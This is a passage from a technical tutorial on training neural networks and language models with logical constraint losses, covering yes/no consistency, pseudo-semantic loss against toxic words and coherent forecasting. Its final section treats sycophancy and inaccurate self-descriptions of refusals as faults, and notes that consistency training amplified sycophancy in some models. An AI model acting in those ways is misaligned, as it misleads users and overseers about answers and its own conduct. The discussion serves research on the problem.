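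Such a layer can also enforce the ACAS Xu rule by checking the sensor readings for another aircraft and, if one is close, removing "clear of conflict" from the options. It cannot enforce classification robustness or the clothing/footwear rule, because both refer to the true class, which is unknown when the network makes a prediction. For those rules, the network has to respond correctly throughout the region, so training and verification are still necessary. A layer and a constraint loss can also work together, with the layer ruling out impossible dice and the loss making the choice among possible ones more robust.

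## Constraint losses on language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a softmax over its vocabulary. These token probabilities don't directly give the truth value of a statement, so evaluating a clause requires a rule for converting them into truth values for its atoms.

### Reading an atom from an answer

The simplest rule is to ask the model. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, use prompts such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability that the next token is "yes" as the soft truth value. Some probability also goes to tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no". Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, remove it by rescaling:

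$$x = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The probability of the statement's own words is a poor substitute, because every continuation competes with all the others. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give the example of a small model that assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The first sentence is true, but so are thousands of others about what a computer is not. They therefore add the entropy of the likeliest continuations, C, to the token's log-odds:

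$$x = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(p) + C\big)$$

e^C is roughly the number of plausible continuations, which is 53 in the first context and 61 in the second. The formula gives about 0.23 and 0.002 for these contexts, but the paper reports 0.58 and 0.001.

Richardson and colleagues used atoms of this kind to test 12 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, without training any. A constraint passed the test if it was more probable than it would be with every atom at 0.5. The rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation holds passed in only 16% to 23% of cases. Larger models often did worse on implications, and the pass rate in the Gemma 3 family fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest. But an implication passes whenever its premise has a probability below 0.25, so the smaller models may have done better partly because they satisfied implications vacuously.

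### Fine-tuning on facts and rules

Calanzone and colleagues trained on 1,072 labelled facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. They applied 2,224 general rules to these entities to get 14,005 specific implications. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 other entities.

They used semantic loss with three constraints. The negation constraint requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true. If the model's probabilities for the two are p and q, the loss is

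$$-\log\big(p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big)$$

The implication constraint fixes the premise to its known truth value and requires that the premise imply the conclusion. When the premise is true, the conclusion must be true too, so semantic loss again reduces to cross-entropy with both statements labelled true. The model therefore can't satisfy the rule vacuously by treating a true premise as false. When the premise is false, the loss provides no gradient for the conclusion. The third constraint combines the other two.

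The first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. One baseline, ConCoRD, leaves the model unchanged and uses a solver to revise answers that conflict. The table gives the F1 score for the truth of test facts, and the share of implications with a premise the model accepts whose conclusion its answers also respect:

| Method | Labelled facts used | Facts, F1 | Implications respected |
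|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Labels only | Premises | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Labels and rules | Premises | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Labels only | 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Labels and rules | 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

About 90% of the facts were false, and the model trained only on premise labels learned to answer "false" to almost everything. The rules helped because they supplied labels for the conclusions. The advantage disappeared once the baseline had enough labels.

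The second experiment used Llama 2, a general language model from 2023, with 7 billion parameters unless the table says otherwise:

| Training | Facts, F1 | Implications respected | Negations respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| None, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| None, step-by-step prompting | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Labels only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation constraint | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
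| Implication constraint | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Combined constraint | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications judged facts about new entities almost perfectly, but it did not learn negation and nearly always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. The combined constraint gave the best balance but somewhat lowered factual accuracy.

The labels-only result is a weak baseline. That model scored just 0.14 on the training entities, so it had not learned its own labels, and the comparison reveals little about what training on labels could achieve. Calanzone and colleagues also report no harm to fluency, but the combined constraint raised the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on ordinary text from 52.3 to 62.2. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

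### Rewording, longer chains and false beliefs

The figures for Llama 2 average over four pairs of answer words, only two of which appeared in training. Separating them shows how far the learned consistency depended on wording:

| Share of negations respected | true/false | yes/no | correct/incorrect | right/wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation constraint | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Combined constraint | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

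With the negation constraint alone, the gain vanished when the answer words changed. The combined constraint transferred much better.

The model's other scores with yes/no suggest that it got its perfect score by answering "yes" to every plain statement and "no" to every negated one. Those answers are consistent under negation, but they include "yes" to the statement that a computer is a bird. The negation loss cannot correct this error because it is the same for a pair of correct answers and for that pair reversed.

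To test longer chains of inference, Calanzone and colleagues used EntailmentBank, a collection of science arguments in which several premises lead to a conclusion, sometimes through intermediate steps. The model trained on implications respected 98% of the inferences at every depth from one to five, while the untrained model's score fell from 87% at depth one to 63% at depth five. But every statement in this test is true, so a model that always agrees gets a perfect score. In the yes/no format, the implication-trained model answered "yes" all 2,557 times. The model trained on the combined constraint sometimes answered "no", and it scored 69% at both depth one and depth five. The test therefore gives little evidence that training on single implications improves longer reasoning.

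Transfer from classes to their members was more convincing, though uneven. After the model was trained on properties of six classes, such as dogs and boats, its F1 score on 432 narrower categories rose from 0.21 to 0.72. Its negation score rose only from 0.26 to 0.42, and its score on reversed implications ("if not Q, then not P") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

Newer models are far more accurate, but rewording can still change their answers. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across reformulations in only 60.3% of question families. Turning on its reasoning mode raised consistency to 85.4%, and the reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. Logical rewrites, such as replacing a rule with its contrapositive, were harder for GPT-5.4-mini than a change to the passive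 voice.

Language models can also be trained for this kind of consistency without a penalty. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) convert each problem into a decision diagram that is identical for all logically equivalent wordings, then feed an encoding of the diagram to the language model. This reduced inconsistency and improved results on unseen logical forms. Unlike a constraint loss, the method needs the logical structure as input when the model answers.

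### Constraints on whole texts

A yes-or-no answer takes one token, but a rule such as "the text contains no insult" applies to a whole sequence. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Finding the probability that the tenth token is a particular word therefore requires summing over every possible choice of the first nine. Computing the probability of even a single-literal constraint is #P-hard for such models in general.

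Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, approximate the model's distribution near one of its own samples. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample a text y from the model.
2. At each position, substitute every possible token in turn and compute the probability of the resulting text.
3. Rescale these probabilities at each position, which gives the probability of each token given all the others in the sample.
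4. Treat the positions as independent with these probabilities, and compute semantic loss with a compiled circuit.

The local distribution in the last step is

$$\tilde p_y(\tilde y) = \prod_i p(\tilde y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where y₋ᵢ is the sample without its i-th token. For n positions and k possible tokens, the method has to score nk texts per sample.

A two-token example shows what this gains. Suppose a model writes AA or BB with probability 0.45 each, and AB or BA with probability 0.05 each. The rule "both tokens are the same" then holds with probability 0.9. Each position is A half the time, so treating the positions as independent from the start gives 0.5. Around a sample of AA or BB, each token has probability 0.9 given the other, so the local estimate is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Around AB or BA, the local estimate is 0.18. Averaging over samples gives 0.756, which is still too low but much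 closer to 0.9 than the independent estimate.

Ahmed and colleagues first tested the loss on small recurrent networks. With the loss, the networks solved 28.2% of Sudoku puzzles with ten missing cells, up from 22.4%. On maps from the game Warcraft, the share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 79.0%.

They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to avoid a list of profanities and slurs. The starting point was an existing method that fine-tunes the model on its own non-toxic text. The measure was the share of prompts for which a separate classifier flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic:

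| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 14.1% | 35.7% |
| The same, with listed words blocked | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the constraint loss | 9.8% | 20.1% |

Blocking the listed words satisfies the rule exactly but left more toxicity than training with the loss did. The loss must have affected more than the listed words, which was useful because the list was only a proxy for toxicity.

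Another approach generates whole sequences with Gumbel-softmax and passes them through a differentiable automaton, which reads each sequence step by step and tracks whether it obeys a rule, such as one event having to follow another. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) uses this to predict the remaining steps of a business process, and *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) applies it to systems that choose actions. Neither paper trains a language model on ordinary text.

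### Making forecasts agree

The strongest recent result from training a language model on logical penalties is in forecasting. Yuan and colleagues started with GPT-5.1, which searched the web and estimated the probability of each event separately. Its estimates often conflicted. For example, a forecaster might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, even though every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%.

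For each question, another model wrote related ones, including the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, to revise the forecasts after reading the estimates and reasoning for the whole group. The penalties were:

| Relation | Penalty |
|---|---|
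| a and b are opposites | (a + b − 1)² |
| Exactly one of several events happens | (sum of probabilities − 1)² |
| a implies b | max(0, a − b) |

These penalties compare probabilities instead of treating the atoms as independent. If the forecasts in the election example were swapped, they would be coherent and the penalty would be zero. The soft violation count for the implication would still be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and minimizing it would push both forecasts towards certainty, which would be a mistake for a forecaster.

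The penalties do not show which forecast is wrong. In the original example, the last penalty pushes 0.5 down and 0.4 up with equal strength. Like the sum-to-one penalty for Sudoku, they also allow uninformative answers, such as 50% for every event and its opposite. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in a model that judges chains of reasoning. When the model was trained only with a loss relating the competing answers, their probabilities tended to become uniform. Yuan and colleagues counter this problem by adding two terms of about equal weight, one for accuracy on events with known outcomes and one for staying close to the original forecasts.

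They tested the model on 1,587 questions published after its release. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a fall is an improvement:

| Method | Brier score | Violations of "exactly one" | Violations of implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Projection onto consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
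| Language model without fine-tuning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation but were less accurate than the fine-tuned model, so consistency alone does not explain that model's gain. Much of the gain came from the written reasoning, since the Brier score improved by only 2.7% without it.

This is good evidence of transfer to new events, but only for the three kinds of relation used in training. The model also receives all the related questions together, so the result does not establish that its answers would be consistent if it were asked each question separately.

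### Which behaviours fit into clauses

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many faults of language models are relations between answers, which training on one answer at a time cannot detect. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Where answers are short and fixed, several such specifications translate directly into clauses:

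| Specification | Atoms | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accept a statement and its negation | a: "yes" to the statement; b: "yes" to its negation | (not a, or not b) |
| Never use a listed word | a: a given position contains the word | (not a), for every position and word |
| Ignore the user's opinion | a: "yes" without the opinion; b: "yes" with it | (not a, or b), (a, or not b) |
| Describe one's own refusals accurately | a: the model says it would refuse; b: it refuses | (not a, or b), (a, or not b) |

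Constraints are harder to apply to longer answers. For sycophancy in open-ended replies, Pres and colleagues require the two replies to be "semantically equivalent". No single token probability measures equivalence, so it needs a separate judge, and the constraint is only as reliable as that judge. Toxicity is hard to measure for the same reason, so Ahmed and colleagues used a word list. Richardson and colleagues likewise restrict their atoms to single tokens and leave paraphrases of varying length to future work.

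Even when a specification can be written as clauses, they may not determine how the model should correct a violation. The two clauses for ignoring the user's opinion hold if the model keeps its original answer, but also if it gives the user's preferred answer whether or not the user states an opinion. Pres and colleagues cite experiments on specially built models in which consistency training amplified sycophancy. They therefore recommend combining a consistency loss with one based on correct answers or an external reward.

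Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can damage a model's consistency and fluency, and that someone could use false rules to steer a model towards conclusions they want.
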